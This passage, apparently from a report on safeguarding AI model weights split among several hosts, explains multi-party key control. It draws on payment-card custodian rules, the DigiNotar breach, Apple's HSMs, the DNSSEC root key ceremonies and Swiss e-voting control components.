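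Consider three hosts that have separate staffs and each require two people to be present. For all three to keep operating when any two people are absent, each host needs four people with access, because both absences might fall at the same host. That makes 12 people in all. A shared team that travelled between the hosts would need only four people, but any two of them could take every share, so the effective threshold would fall from 6 to 2.

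Adding people at one host does not lower the effective threshold if none of them has access elsewhere, but it gives a recruiter more choice. With two people at each host, only one group of six can rebuild the weights. With four at each host, there are six possible pairs per host and 216 possible groups.

A lower mathematical threshold requires fewer staff. A 2-of-3 scheme still works with one host out of action, so three people at each host, or nine in all, are enough to cover any two absences. However, a thief also needs only two shares, which lowers the effective threshold from 6 to 4.

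People are most tempted to break the separation when someone is suddenly missing. Brewer and Nash imagine that User-B falls ill and management wants User-A to take over a company's file. This is safe only if User-A has never opened a competitor's file, and a system that records only current permissions cannot show whether User-A has. The hosts may already know that a replacement has had access to another host's share. If host A borrows one of host B's administrators for a week to make up its pair, the effective threshold of the 3-of-3 scheme falls from 6 administrators to 5. It stays at 5 after she returns to host B, until the hosts refresh their shares.

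## Key custodians for hardware security modules in the payment-card industry

When a customer types a PIN into a cash machine, the machine encrypts it and sends it through one or more payment firms to the bank that issued the card. Anyone who had a firm's keys could read every PIN that passed through it. Payment firms therefore keep the keys in hardware security modules and divide the most important key among several employees. The rules for choosing these employees depend on who manages them and which parts of the key they held in the past. Hosts that store shares of model weights would need to check the same things about their own staff.

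The rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021). The council writes security standards for the payment-card industry, and card brands such as Visa enforce them. The council's *Read Me First* (2025) describes plans for a broader key-management standard that should eventually replace the PIN requirements, after an overlap of probably at least a year. The final version of the new standard came out in September 2026, according to *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026), a post by the assessment firm usd, but companies cannot yet obtain certification under it.

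### How a module receives its master key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys without revealing them. A payment firm's server sends the module an encrypted PIN. The module decrypts it, re-encrypts it under a key shared with the next firm, and returns the result, so the server never handles a readable PIN.

Firms use many keys, but the module needs to protect only the master key. It can encrypt the other keys under the master key, and the firm can then store them in an ordinary database. If the master key leaks, the firm must replace every key encrypted under it. Similarly, a host of model weights could keep its share encrypted on disk and store only the encryption key in the module, since a share that takes up terabytes is too big to fit. The module would not protect the share after the host had decrypted it for use.

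Somebody has to put the master key into a new module. If one employee typed it in, that employee would know it. Instead, several employees, called key custodians, each enter one component, and the module combines the components internally. A common way to combine them is exclusive-or, which compares two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| First custodian's component | 1010 |
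| Second custodian's component | 0110 |
| Key | 1100 |

This is additive sharing with numbers that wrap round after 1, so 1 + 1 = 0. The first custodian knows only 1010. Each of the 16 possible keys matches exactly one second component, so the first custodian learns nothing about the key as long as the second component is random. If the second custodian chose 0000 because it was easy, the key would be 1010, the same as the first component.

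Cutting the key in half would be much weaker. Someone who held the first half of 1100 would know the key began with 11 and would have only four keys to try. The PCI Security Standards Council rules this out by requiring that a single component not convey "any knowledge of any part of the actual cryptographic key".

Components provide what the industry calls split knowledge, which means that nobody knows the whole key. Dual control means that nobody can use the key alone. A firm can have split knowledge without dual control. For example, if two custodians load the master key but one administrator can then operate the module alone, she can use the key without knowing it.

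The custodians' job may continue long after the module starts running, because firms are allowed to keep the components of the master key in case the module fails. Firms must normally destroy the components of other keys once they have loaded them successfully.

### Who may hold a component

The PCI Security Standards Council tells firms to appoint as few custodians as they can work with, for example one primary and one backup for each component. Custodians may be employees or contractors. Each custodian, including the backups, signs a form that authorises their access, gives its starting date and lists their responsibilities. A manager also signs the form. A key with three components and a backup for each therefore has six custodians, and eight groups of three could rebuild it.

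The firm puts each paper component in an opaque, numbered, tamper-evident envelope. It keeps each custodian's envelope in a separate secure container that only that custodian and their backup can open. Storing two custodians' envelopes in one safe does not meet the requirement, because only an instruction would stop a custodian from opening the wrong one.

Firms that send components to each other must use at least two separate channels, such as two courier companies. Sending them on different days with the same courier is not enough, since that courier would handle both.

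Two people must badge in together to enter a room where a firm prints components, and an alarm must sound if either stays there alone for more than 30 seconds. Cameras record the room but not the keyboards or combination locks on which people enter codes. People who can enter the room must not have access to the place where the firm stores the recordings, so nobody who handles components can delete the footage.

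The council's central rule is that no one person may have access to enough components or shares to rebuild the key. This limits each custodian to one share in a 2-of-3 scheme, but a custodian in a 3-of-5 scheme may hold two, because rebuilding the key still takes a second person.

This is much weaker than requiring a separate custodian for every share. In any t-of-n scheme, one person may hold t − 1 shares, so the rule guarantees only that reconstruction takes at least two people, however large t is. A firm that wants a 5-of-9 scheme to require five people must add its own rule that nobody may hold more than one share. If model weights were divided among three hosts and all three shares were needed to rebuild them, the payment industry's rule would allow one contractor to have access at two of the hosts.

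### Managers and former custodians

A firm could give each component to a different person but have all of those people report to one manager. The council therefore requires that custodians who together could form a key "must not directly report to the same individual", so that they are "free from undue influence". A manager and her direct subordinates also must not hold enough components between them to form the key.

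In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two custodians can rebuild the key, so the custodians of the three shares need three different managers. The rules for such a scheme with shares A, B and C work out as follows:

| Arrangement | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| One manager supervises the custodians of A and B | No |
| A manager holds A and her direct subordinate holds B | No |
| A former custodian of A takes over B | No |
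| The primary and backup custodians of A have the same manager | Yes |
| The custodians of A and B have different managers, who report to the same director | Yes |

When the key needs all three components, the requirement is looser. Two of the custodians may have the same manager, provided the third reports to someone else.

A two-person rule would permit the first arrangement in the table because it does not address who could pressure both people. The reporting-line rule deals with that pressure before anyone opens a safe, but it covers only direct managers, so the director in the last arrangement could still order both managers to have the components brought out.

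The council lets firms that are too small to have enough managers use procedures instead. Custodians must not report to each other, so their manager cannot also be a custodian. The firm must train custodians not to share components with their manager and to report violations, and custodians must sign an agreement confirming the requirement. One manager can still supervise everyone who holds a component, so the protection depends on custodians refusing to hand over components if the person who decides their pay asks for them. The council does not specify how small a firm must be to qualify.

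The ban on former custodians is a form of history-based separation that prevents one person from collecting components over time. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the council forbids "current or prior knowledge of more than one share", so a custodian who has guarded share A may not take over share B while the firm still uses the key.

A promotion can also break the reporting-line rule. If the custodian of share A becomes the manager of the custodian of share B, the two form a combination that the council forbids, even though neither has handled a new share. Firms therefore have to check for compliance whenever they reorganise, as well as when they appoint custodians.

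Applied across hosts of model weights, the payment industry's reporting-line rule could prohibit arrangements that a ban on shared staff would allow. For example, a maintenance contractor might send one engineer to host A and another to host B. No one would have access to both shares, but both engineers might report to the same manager at the contractor. The rule would prohibit this if two shares were enough to rebuild the weights.

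### How assessors check the rules

Assessors follow the tests that the council publishes beside each requirement. They check reporting lines by comparing the list of custodians with the organisation chart. They also interview custodians about the procedures, inspect the envelopes and safes, and ask the personnel department whether it carries out background checks.

Whenever a custodian takes a key component out of storage, the log must show the time, the purpose and the envelope number. The custodian and a witness who is not a custodian of that component both sign the log. If an envelope number doesn't match the log, the firm must treat the mismatch as a possible sign of compromise. When a firm destroys a key, a witness who holds no part of it must sign an affidavit.

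One of the tests is close to what hosts of model weights would need. To check that nobody can both enter the printing room and reach the stored camera recordings, the assessor obtains the access list for each and looks for names that appear on both. The same comparison would show whether two hosts shared staff, although a payment firm has the advantage of owning both lists.

Payment firms already face a version of this problem when two of them share a key. The council bans any one person from having access to enough components to form a key, and the ban applies to the whole key, including components in transit between firms. A contractor who handled one component for the sender and another for the receiver would break the rule if two components were enough to form the key. But an assessor who examined one firm's custodian forms would see only half of the contractor's access.

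The assessment schedule also limits what assessors can see. Under the current PIN programme, they reassess a firm every two years, but the firm has to keep camera recordings of the printing room for only 45 days. A firm that keeps only the required recordings can show an assessor about 6% of the period since the last visit. When assessors watch a key being created, it may be a demonstration staged for them. Most of their evidence about what happened between visits comes from logs written by the people they are checking.

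An assessor also cannot tell whether a custodian has photographed a component, or whether two custodians with different managers are close friends. The module itself is easier to check. Under the rules for facilities that load keys into payment terminals, which SECURITM reproduces online, the assessor must look up the module's model in public lists of approved devices.

Assessors may become too familiar with a firm. Visa's *Updates to PCI PIN Security Requirements* reminds firms to change both the assessing company and the individual assessors after two consecutive reviews of a facility, unless Visa approves an exception. With one review every two years, the same assessor could cover a facility for about four years.

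### Missing card records at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create false certificates for hundreds of sites, including Google and Skype. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that the investigators' findings suggested someone had used false certificates to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran for almost two months. DigiNotar went bankrupt after the attack.

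DigiNotar kept its signing keys in an HSM, and an operator had to insert a smartcard to activate a key. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach for the Dutch interior ministry and published its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues), in 2012. In a passage quoted in CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach, Fox-IT details extent of compromise*, the investigators explain that the intruder could not have issued false certificates with a key that was inactive throughout the intrusion. Since the intruder did issue them, somebody must have activated at least some of the keys with a card and left them active long enough to be used.

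DigiNotar had no records of whether or when staff had used smartcards to activate keys, according to investigators quoted in Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. The exception was a server that issued certificates for retail payments, whose card had reportedly been in a vault the whole time.

A reader's comment on Schneier on Security quotes a Slate article reporting that the investigators' "best guess" was that staff had left the cards for a few computers permanently in place. This is a guess reported third-hand, but it would explain how an intruder with no physical access to the cards could use the keys. On this account, the module kept the keys secret, but because the card was always in the slot, using them no longer required anyone's consent.

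The PIN requirements do not apply to website certificates, and the council published their first version in October 2011, after the break-in. But they require a firm that cannot document that it has managed a key under split knowledge and dual control ever since creating it to treat the gap as a possible compromise and investigate. Under that rule, DigiNotar's missing card records would have been a warning in themselves. SecurityWeek reported that the intruder controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and altered log files to hide the activity. The intruder could not have altered signatures on paper in a safe that way.

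Hosts of model weights would be under strong pressure to leave their cards in place, because the weights are constantly in use and a host could hardly ask two custodians to approve each use of its share. A host could more realistically require two custodians when it starts the system or changes the software, and limit what the machines can do in between. In particular, the machines should be able to compute with the share but not export it.

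### Modules without custodians

Apple took the opposite approach with the HSMs that help its customers recover their passwords. An iPhone stores passwords in an encrypted collection called a keychain, and Apple keeps an encrypted copy online. A group of HSMs guards a record containing the information needed to unlock that copy. When a user tries to recover the keychain, a majority of the HSMs must agree before they release the record.

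The modules' permanent software, or firmware, limits the number of attempts. After several failures, the user has to ask Apple's support staff for more attempts, and after the tenth failure the modules destroy the record. Changing the firmware would require administrative access cards, which Apple says it has destroyed. Apple also says that the modules delete the private key protecting the records if anyone tries to alter the firmware or reach the key.

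Once Apple has destroyed the cards, its employees cannot change the firmware, even if someone bribes them or a court or director orders them to. In terms of the effective threshold, no group of employees of any size has enough access, as long as the firmware has no serious flaw and nobody copied the cards before Apple destroyed them. Outsiders have to trust that Apple did destroy them. A signed affidavit from an independent witness, like the one payment firms need when they destroy a key, would be better evidence, though a witness could not rule out an earlier copy.

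Apple gives up the ability to repair firmware faults in existing modules. If it found one, it would have to set up new modules and move its customers to them. It also cannot make an exception for a customer who has forgotten a code and used up all ten attempts.

Hosts of model weights would find these losses harder to accept. Apple's modules apply a few rules that rarely need to change, whereas a host would have to update its software for new models and faster methods of computation. If it had destroyed its administrative cards, each update would mean setting up new machines, and the people setting them up would regain access until they destroyed the new cards. A host could more easily use the design for a single module that holds the key to its stored share. But if that module deleted the key in response to a false alarm, the host would lose its share. In a scheme that needs every share,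 the owner could then restore the model only from a backup, which would need its own custodians.

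## The DNSSEC root key ceremony

Apple's customers have to trust that the company destroyed its cards. The organisation that holds the top key of the internet's domain name system also stores that key in HSMs, but it publishes its procedures, broadcasts the sessions in which it uses the key, and gives some of the keys to its locks to people who work elsewhere. These outsiders can see whether the staff follow the rules, but they have much less power to stop the staff from acting without them.

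### What the root key signs

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Under its original design, a computer could not tell a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, a set of extensions, adds digital signatures. The root, the top level of the system, signs a record identifying the key of .org, and .org signs a record identifying the key of example.org. A computer that checks signatures therefore needs only the root's key in advance.

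The root has two keys, and different organisations hold them. Verisign, an American company, signs the root's records every day with the zone-signing key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) holds the key-signing key, which it uses mainly to sign the list of the root's current keys, including Verisign's. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names. It performs the IANA function for ICANN, and PTI's rules appear on the IANA website.

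Verisign changes its key every quarter, so PTI has to sign new lists each time. In one session, PTI signs all the lists for the coming quarter, which is divided into nine slots of about ten days. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next, and Verisign publishes them in turn. The session has to take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins, which leaves about a month to try again if something goes wrong. PTI's key can stay in a safe between sessions. Hosts of model weights could not work like this, because they cannot compute the answers to next quarter's questions in advance.

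Anyone who secretly used the root key once, even without copying it, could sign a list that included a key of their own and then use that key to forge answers for any domain name. PTI's rules therefore have to control use of the key as well as keep it secret.

### Seven people in four roles

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people from four roles to reach and activate the key. The eighth edition (PTI, 2025) keeps the same numbers.

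| Role | Number needed | Drawn from | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | PTI or ICANN staff | Entry to the inner rooms, with the witness; a guard key that fits every deposit box |
| Internal witness | 1 | PTI or ICANN staff | Entry to the inner rooms, with the administrator |
| Safe security controller | 2 | PTI or ICANN staff | The combination of one safe each |
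| Crypto officer | 3 of 7 | Outside volunteers | The key to their own deposit box |

No one in these roles can open a safe alone. The administrator and the witness can enter the safe room together but know neither combination. The controllers each know one combination, but they and the officers may enter only under escort. Before anyone takes up a role, PTI checks their previous jobs, references, education and, where national law permits, finances. It repeats the background check at least every five years.

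For a signing session, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets a higher minimum of nine people. It adds a system administrator, who deals with faulty equipment, and a second internal witness. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in an inner room, so the group needs the extra witness if it splits up.

### A ceremony step by step

PTI calls these sessions key ceremonies and writes a script for each one. A signing ceremony runs roughly as follows:

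1. Verisign sends PTI a request containing the public halves of its keys for the coming quarter. PTI's staff compute a hash of the request, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file, and confirm it with Verisign by telephone or another separate channel.
2. On the day, the administrator and the internal witness let the group into the ceremony room. They then escort the officers and controllers into the safe room, a cage that opens only from the ceremony room.
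3. One controller opens the equipment safe, which contains the HSM. The other opens the credentials safe, which contains the officers' deposit boxes.
4. Each officer opens their box with the administrator's help, since the lock needs both the officer's key and the guard key. The box contains the officer's smart card in a numbered, tamper-evident bag.
5. Back in the ceremony room, staff set up the module with a computer that has no network connection. Three officers' cards activate it, one after another.
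6. The administrator loads Verisign's request from a portable drive. Either a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out the hash, in person or over a loudspeaker, or the software checks the request against the previous one.
7. The module signs the lists. The administrator copies the signatures to a portable drive and shuts the module down.
8. The participants seal the cards and the module in signed, numbered bags, lock them in their safes and complete the logs.

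Enough officers to meet the threshold must stay while the module is active. This prevents staff from leaving the activation cards permanently in place, as investigators suspected had happened at DigiNotar.

PTI also publishes records of its ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, which covers a 2020 ceremony, includes the script, an annotated copy, footage from three cameras, the logs and the operating system of the signing computer, and a recording of the live broadcast. A specialist who was not in the room can use these records to check what the computer did, months or years later. A public accounting firm audits the operation every year.

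This public record partly makes up for a weakness in the choice of witnesses. The US Air Force accepts a second person only if they can immediately recognise a wrong act. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the outsiders should know the operating environment or commit to learning about it, but strong technical knowledge is not the main criterion. An officer can follow the script line by line and compare the hash on the screen with the one Verisign reads out. Judging whether the software is trustworthy takes an expert with more time, who can work from the published files.

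### Fourteen officers and seven recovery holders

PTI has two sites, one in El Segundo, California, and one in the eastern United States. Each has its own seven crypto officers, and no officer may serve at both. Each site holds a complete working copy of the key, so an intruder who could use the key at one site would gain nothing from access to the other. Having separate officers therefore does not make theft harder in the way that separate staffs would for hosts that each hold only a share of a model's weights.

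PTI also keeps encrypted backups in case all its modules fail. Its older modules encrypt the backup with a second key, the storage master key. PTI has divided this key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Seven recovery key share holders each keep one share on a smart card in a bank deposit box or similar place, and must prove once a year that they still have it.

Five shares can't restore the key without the encrypted backup, which is kept in PTI's equipment safe. The administrator, an internal witness and a safe controller are all needed to reach it. Restoring the key therefore requires at least five outsiders and three members of staff.

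PTI does not have to create new shares when a holder retires. The retiring holder brings the share in its sealed bag, the administrator and a witness check the bag's number, and the new holder takes it over. If the retiring holder had copied the share, the copy would still work. PTI can divide a new recovery key into new shares, but all seven holders must attend. Hosts of model weights could refresh their shares over a network, which would be easier to do at every change of staff.

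The officers and recovery holders together are called trusted community representatives. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names 21 active ones:

| Group | Representatives and countries |
|---|---|
| Crypto officers, eastern site | George Michaelson (Australia), Pia Gruvö (Sweden), Ondřej Filip (Czech Republic), Lodrina Cherne (United States), Nomsa Rujeko Mwayenga (Zimbabwe), Hugo Salgado Hernández (Chile), Dileepa Lathsara (Sri Lanka) |
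| Crypto officers, El Segundo | Fabian Arbogast (Tanzania), Ralf Weber (Germany), Amante Morales Alvaran (Philippines), Siren Hofvander (Sweden), Ólafur Guðmundsson (Iceland), Jorge Etges (Brazil), Subramanian Moonesamy (Mauritius) |
| Recovery key share holders | Sebastian Castro (New Zealand), Ondřej Surý (Czech Republic), Kristian Ørmen (Denmark), Jiankang Yao (China), Bevil Wooding (Trinidad and Tobago), John Curran (United States), David Lawrence (United States) |

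The representatives come from 17 countries, and another 12 people are backups. The work is unpaid, so PTI cannot pressure a representative through their salary, as a manager at a payment firm could pressure a key custodian.

Crypto officers become eligible for compulsory retirement after five years, but PTI replaces at most one of them for this reason at each ceremony. Three of the current 14 have served more than five years. Recovery holders have no term limit, and three of them have held their shares since 2010.

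Choosing people from different countries protects the recovery shares better than it protects the officers' smart cards. The seven recovery holders live in six countries, with at most two in any one, so no single government could order five holders on its own territory to give up their shares. The seven officers at each site live in seven countries, but their cards are all in the United States. An American court could issue an order to PTI, whose staff control the building and the safes.

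### Rules against overlapping roles

Each person may hold only one trusted role, so nobody can fill two of the seven places in a ceremony. An internal witness, for example, cannot also be a safe controller. The two safe controllers in the table come from separate lists, and a person who knows the combination of one safe may not serve as controller of the other.

The rule allows administrators, witnesses and system administrators to perform the same role at both sites, but controllers and officers must stay at one. PTI restricts people who hold a combination or a deposit-box key more tightly than those who run or supervise the ceremony.

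Another rule separates the staffs of PTI and Verisign. Nobody may take part in the multi-person control of both the key-signing key and the zone-signing key. Of the rules examined so far, this is the closest to a ban on shared staff between two hosts, because it applies across companies and covers everyone who helps control either key.

Keeping the staff who control the root's two keys apart has a more limited effect than it would for divided weights, because the keys are not shares of one secret. Someone who could secretly use Verisign's zone-signing key could forge root records directly, and someone who could use PTI's key-signing key could approve a zone-signing key of their own. An attacker therefore needs only one key and does not have to recruit people from both organisations. The separation does prevent a corrupt employee at PTI from also misusing Verisign's key, and it gives each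 organisation a reason to check what the other sends.

Compliance is probably easy, as few people work for both organisations. A shared contractor would be harder to spot. Verisign works under its own practice statement, which IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists separately. PTI's auditors must be independent of PTI, ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's auditor, so neither audit firm would routinely see both staff lists.

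Auditors may not take part in the multi-person control of either key, so they do not check logs of actions they took part in.

Nobody affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign may be a community representative. When ICANN (2010) first invited volunteers, it also excluded people affiliated with the US Department of Commerce. The current criteria do not mention the department.

### Representatives with the same employer

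The published rules do not clearly prevent two representatives from working for the same company. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires crypto officers to come from "organizationally separate parties not affiliated with PTI, ICANN, or Verisign". Read strictly, this could mean the representatives' employers must be separate from one another. But the practice statement uses almost the same phrase to explain that representatives come from outside the management of the root, which suggests they need only be separate from the three named organisations.

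The selection criteria support the looser reading. They bar people from those three organisations and call for a group with varied countries, cultures, skills and experience, but have no rule about a common employer. IANA's public list gives each person's country but not their employer, so an outsider could not check compliance from the list alone.

The clearest limit in IANA's policy is that no person or organisation may ever hold the complete recovery key. A company that employed five recovery holders would arguably break this rule, since five shares are enough to rebuild the key, but a company that employed four would not. The policy has no equivalent rule for crypto officers. If three officers at one site worked for the same company, their employer could put pressure on all three, and PTI would still have the required number of outsiders present.

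A representative who took a job at Verisign would no longer qualify, but one who joined another representative's employer apparently still would. Hosts of model weights could avoid this gap by recording each custodian's employer and checking the whole list whenever a custodian changed jobs. The payment industry's rule on managers would also cover some of these cases.

### What the outsiders can withhold

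A crypto officer takes home the metal key to a deposit box that holds the officer's smart card. The box is in a safe in a building that PTI controls. The card has a PIN, but IANA's policy sets it to 11223344 for every card and publishes it, so the module cannot verify that the person using the card is the officer. The officer therefore relies entirely on the deposit box's lock to keep the card from PTI's staff.

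PTI has a procedure for opening that lock without the officer. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff first look for another date if too few officers can attend. If the current signatures would expire before then, they drill the boxes, filming the event and preparing signed statements about it. If time permits, officers can instead send their keys ahead in tamper-evident packaging.

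This lowers the effective threshold for activating the module from the usual seven people to four, all of whom work for PTI or ICANN. The administrator, one internal witness and the two safe controllers can reach the module and the safe that holds the cards, and drilling three boxes gives them everything else they need. The number could be lower still, since PTI also has a procedure for forcing a safe when its combination is lost.

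The recovery holders have much more control. If all the modules have failed and the holders are unavailable, PTI's procedure is to generate a temporary new key. The procedure includes no way to restore the old key without them, because PTI does not have their cards. The officers' locks mainly provide detection, by making it obvious that staff have acted without the officers, while the recovery holders can exclude PTI by preventing it from decrypting the backup.

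| Safeguard | Main protection | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safe combinations and paired entry | Excludes any employee acting alone | Several employees have to act together |
| Officers' deposit-box keys | Detection | Staff can drill the boxes but leave visible damage |
| Recovery holders' cards | Exclusion | The cards are outside PTI's premises |
| Scripts, cameras and outside witnesses | Detection | They expose a wrong act but cannot physically prevent it |

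This exclusion may be weaker for PTI's newer modules, which use a different key, the domain key, to move the root key between devices. According to PTI's 2025 practice statement, either five of seven recovery holders or five of seven crypto officers can rebuild the domain key. If the officers' credentials for this are in the same deposit boxes as their other cards, PTI's staff could also get them by drilling the boxes.

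ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) describes three tasks for the officers: making the secure materials accessible, watching the procedure and attesting that staff conducted it properly. PTI can drill to reach the materials without the officers, but it cannot produce an independent officer's attestation. The officers are also free to refuse, as IANA's 2022 procedure notes that no contract binds them to perform their duties. A public refusal by several of them would embarrass an organisation that depends on trust.

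Officers might not see a damaged box for up to about six months if the alarms and cameras failed or the people who monitored them were involved. PTI splits its four ceremonies a year evenly between two sites, and officers have no access to a site between its ceremonies. Staff review the logs after each ceremony and whenever an alert suggests a problem.

### The safe that failed and the absent officers

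In February 2020 a faulty lock kept the operator from opening one of the two safes at El Segundo. Staff had the safe drilled open, and ceremony 40 took place a few days late. The delay did no harm because PTI signs well in advance. The episode showed that the emergency plan of forcing a lock works in practice.

Ceremony 41 followed on 23 April 2020, when the pandemic had made travel difficult. Four crypto officers handed over their credentials in advance, and staff members acted as their surrogates. According to IANA's record, the purpose of the ceremony was to sign the keys for the last two quarters of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021, so one session produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

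The module received enough cards to meet its threshold, but people from one organisation now performed every role needed to use the key. The cards could not reveal this because they identify a credential and not the person who presents it. A calculation of the effective threshold from the staff present would have included seven people, all under the same senior management.

The outsiders kept some influence. Any of the four officers could have declined to hand over their credentials, and the public could watch the live broadcast. But an officer who saw something wrong on the screen could only object remotely, and could not keep a card out of the module as they could have in the room.

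The nine months of signatures also needed an exception, because PTI normally does not create signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. On 7 April 2020, 16 days before the ceremony, PTI revised its key management policy and its disaster procedure to cover additional signatures. Under the current rules, PTI keeps the extra signatures in secure storage and passes them to Verisign as they come due. Both organisations must consent, and their executive managers must approve. PTI's change logs show that it specified the level of management approval only in November 2020, after it had used the exception.

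A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives approves such changes to the rules, and the community representatives have no vote on it. A general disaster clause in the 2025 practice statement also allows "variances" from procedural and technical controls. These variances must be limited to what signing requires, restrict sensitive operations to trusted people and preserve a record of who handled what. PTI's management must consent to them, document them and announce them, but the officers' consent is not required.

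PTI had good reasons for its decisions in 2020. If the signatures had expired, computers that check DNSSEC would have started to reject answers from the root, and much of the internet would have stopped working for their users. But PTI can grant exceptions that benefit itself. If a company that hosted a share of model weights had the same power, a director could declare an emergency and replace the outside custodians with loyal employees. Hosts could reduce this risk by requiring the consent of some of the absent custodians, or of another host, before any substitution.

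### Replacing a key after misuse

PTI can rely on detection because it can replace the root key. It has committed to being able to publish a temporary replacement within 48 hours if it suspects that someone has stolen the key. The damage might still be serious, but the stolen key would lose its value as the computers that check signatures adopted the new one. A company cannot cancel a stolen copy of a model. If the hosts of weight shares learned from camera footage that someone had combined the shares the night before, the thief would still have a working model.

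A planned replacement is slow. PTI's rules provide for a new key after five years, but the key introduced in 2018 stayed in use for eight. In *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, a presentation for network operators, Arends (2026) counts the 2026 replacement as the second since the root was first signed in 2010. The successor first appeared in the root on 11 January 2025. Computers that update automatically will trust a new key only after it has appeared, signed by the old one, for at least 30 days (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026).

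The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, JPRS. ICANN had received reports of effects on some systems and was still assessing them. PTI is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

PTI signs for a quarter at a time, so the signatures for the switch came from an earlier ceremony. *Root KSK Ceremony 62* records that PTI signed for the last quarter of 2026 at El Segundo on 12 August and planned to destroy two old HSMs in the same session. *DNSSEC Information* gives 12 November 2026 as the date for ceremony 63, which covers the first quarter of 2027, including the revocation period. The crypto officers finish their part months before a new key takes over, so they do not have to be on duty that day.

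### The proposal for several key operators

A proposal filed with the US government in 2008 would have divided the key-signing key among several organisations, called root key operators. This arrangement would have been much closer than the present system to a group of hosts with one share each, because outside organisations would have held parts of the key itself, whereas today's crypto officers hold keys to boxes on PTI's premises. If using the key had required several operators, no single operator's management could have waived the threshold by appointing its own staff as surrogates.

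The government, which then oversaw the root, did not adopt the proposal. ICANN became the sole operator of the key-signing key, Verisign kept the zone-signing key, and ICANN recruited the community representatives in 2010. PTI's current rules do not explain why one operator was preferable to several, so the reasons can only be inferred from how the system works.

Continuity is a likely reason for using a single operator. The root needs new signatures every quarter, and a dispute or bankruptcy among several operators could have prevented them from reaching the threshold. A threshold below the full number of operators would have covered the loss of one or two, but not a disagreement that split the group. A single operator can also respond faster. PTI promises to restore essential operations within 48 hours of a disaster, which would be harder if several organisations in different countries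 first had to agree that a disaster had occurred.

These considerations matter less for a frontier AI model. If the hosts of its shares had a dispute, the model's users would lose service until the hosts resolved it or the owner restored a backup. That outage could be expensive but would be temporary, while a thief could keep a stolen copy of the weights indefinitely. For the root key, a long interruption would be worse than theft, because it would affect everyone whose computer checks DNSSEC signatures, while PTI can replace a stolen key.

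## Election keys: Swiss control components and a lost trustee key

In many electronic elections, several parties each hold part of one decryption key, and all of them must take part to decrypt the votes. Swiss law also forbids anyone with access to one part from having access to another, although one company may run most of the parts. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional society of cryptographers, relied on three independent trustees for its 2025 election, and nobody could count the votes after one of them lost a private key.

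### Decrypting votes without rebuilding the key

An online voter's device encrypts the vote, and somebody has to decrypt the votes to count them. An official who held the whole key could find out how each person voted, or count early and tell a candidate who was ahead. Estonia's internet voting system long relied on a single key in a hardware security module (HSM), so voters had to trust the module and everyone who could operate it.

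Alternatively, several trustees can each create a secret number and apply it to the encrypted votes separately. The small example below uses ElGamal encryption, a common choice for elections. Every result is the remainder after division by 23.

1. Three trustees choose the secret numbers 2, 3 and 4. Each raises 5 to the power of their own number and publishes the result: 2, 10 and 4. Multiplied together, these give the election's public key, 11.
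2. A voter's device represents the vote as 2 and picks a random number, 3. It raises the public key to that power to get a mask, 20, and multiplies the vote by the mask to get 17. It sends 17 together with a hint, which is 5³, or 10.
3. Each trustee raises the hint to the power of their secret number. The results are 8, 11 and 18.
4. The product of these three results is 20, which is the mask. The vote must be 2, because 2 × 20 leaves a remainder of 17.

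Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out a trustee's secret number from the published one. Two trustees who pooled their results, 8 and 11, would still not know the mask. The trustees never add their secret numbers together, so the whole key never exists in one place. Each trustee makes only one short calculation per encrypted vote, which takes far less computation than running a language model on shares.

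### Four components, of which one must be honest

Switzerland held more than 300 online voting trials in 15 cantons between 2004 and 2019, when both providers withdrew their systems. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), which explains the rules for the relaunch, says that independent experts found significant flaws in published source code that earlier certifications had missed. The Chancellery must authorise each online vote, and it now commissions most of the security examinations, which the cantons or system operators used to commission.

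The new rules took effect on 1 July 2022 and center on control components. The German text, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Verordnung der BK über die elektronische Stimmabgabe* (2022), defines these as independent parts of the system that differ in design and are run by different people. Article 8 of the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022) requires that votes stay secret and any manipulation be detectable, even if only one component in each group works correctly. The annex sets the number at four and lets designers assume that one of them is honest, "leaving open which one it is".

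The first of the components' two jobs is to help voters check, while voting is open, that nobody has altered their votes. Each voter receives a sheet by post with a code for every possible answer. The components compute a code from the encrypted vote, and the voter compares the code on the screen with the one on the sheet. If malware has changed a yes to a no, the codes won't match. An attacker who tries to guess the right code may have at most a 0.1% chance of success.

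After voting closes, each component shuffles the encrypted votes and partly decrypts them. A single secret shuffle is enough to break the link between voters and votes, so one honest component protects secrecy even if the others record everything they do.

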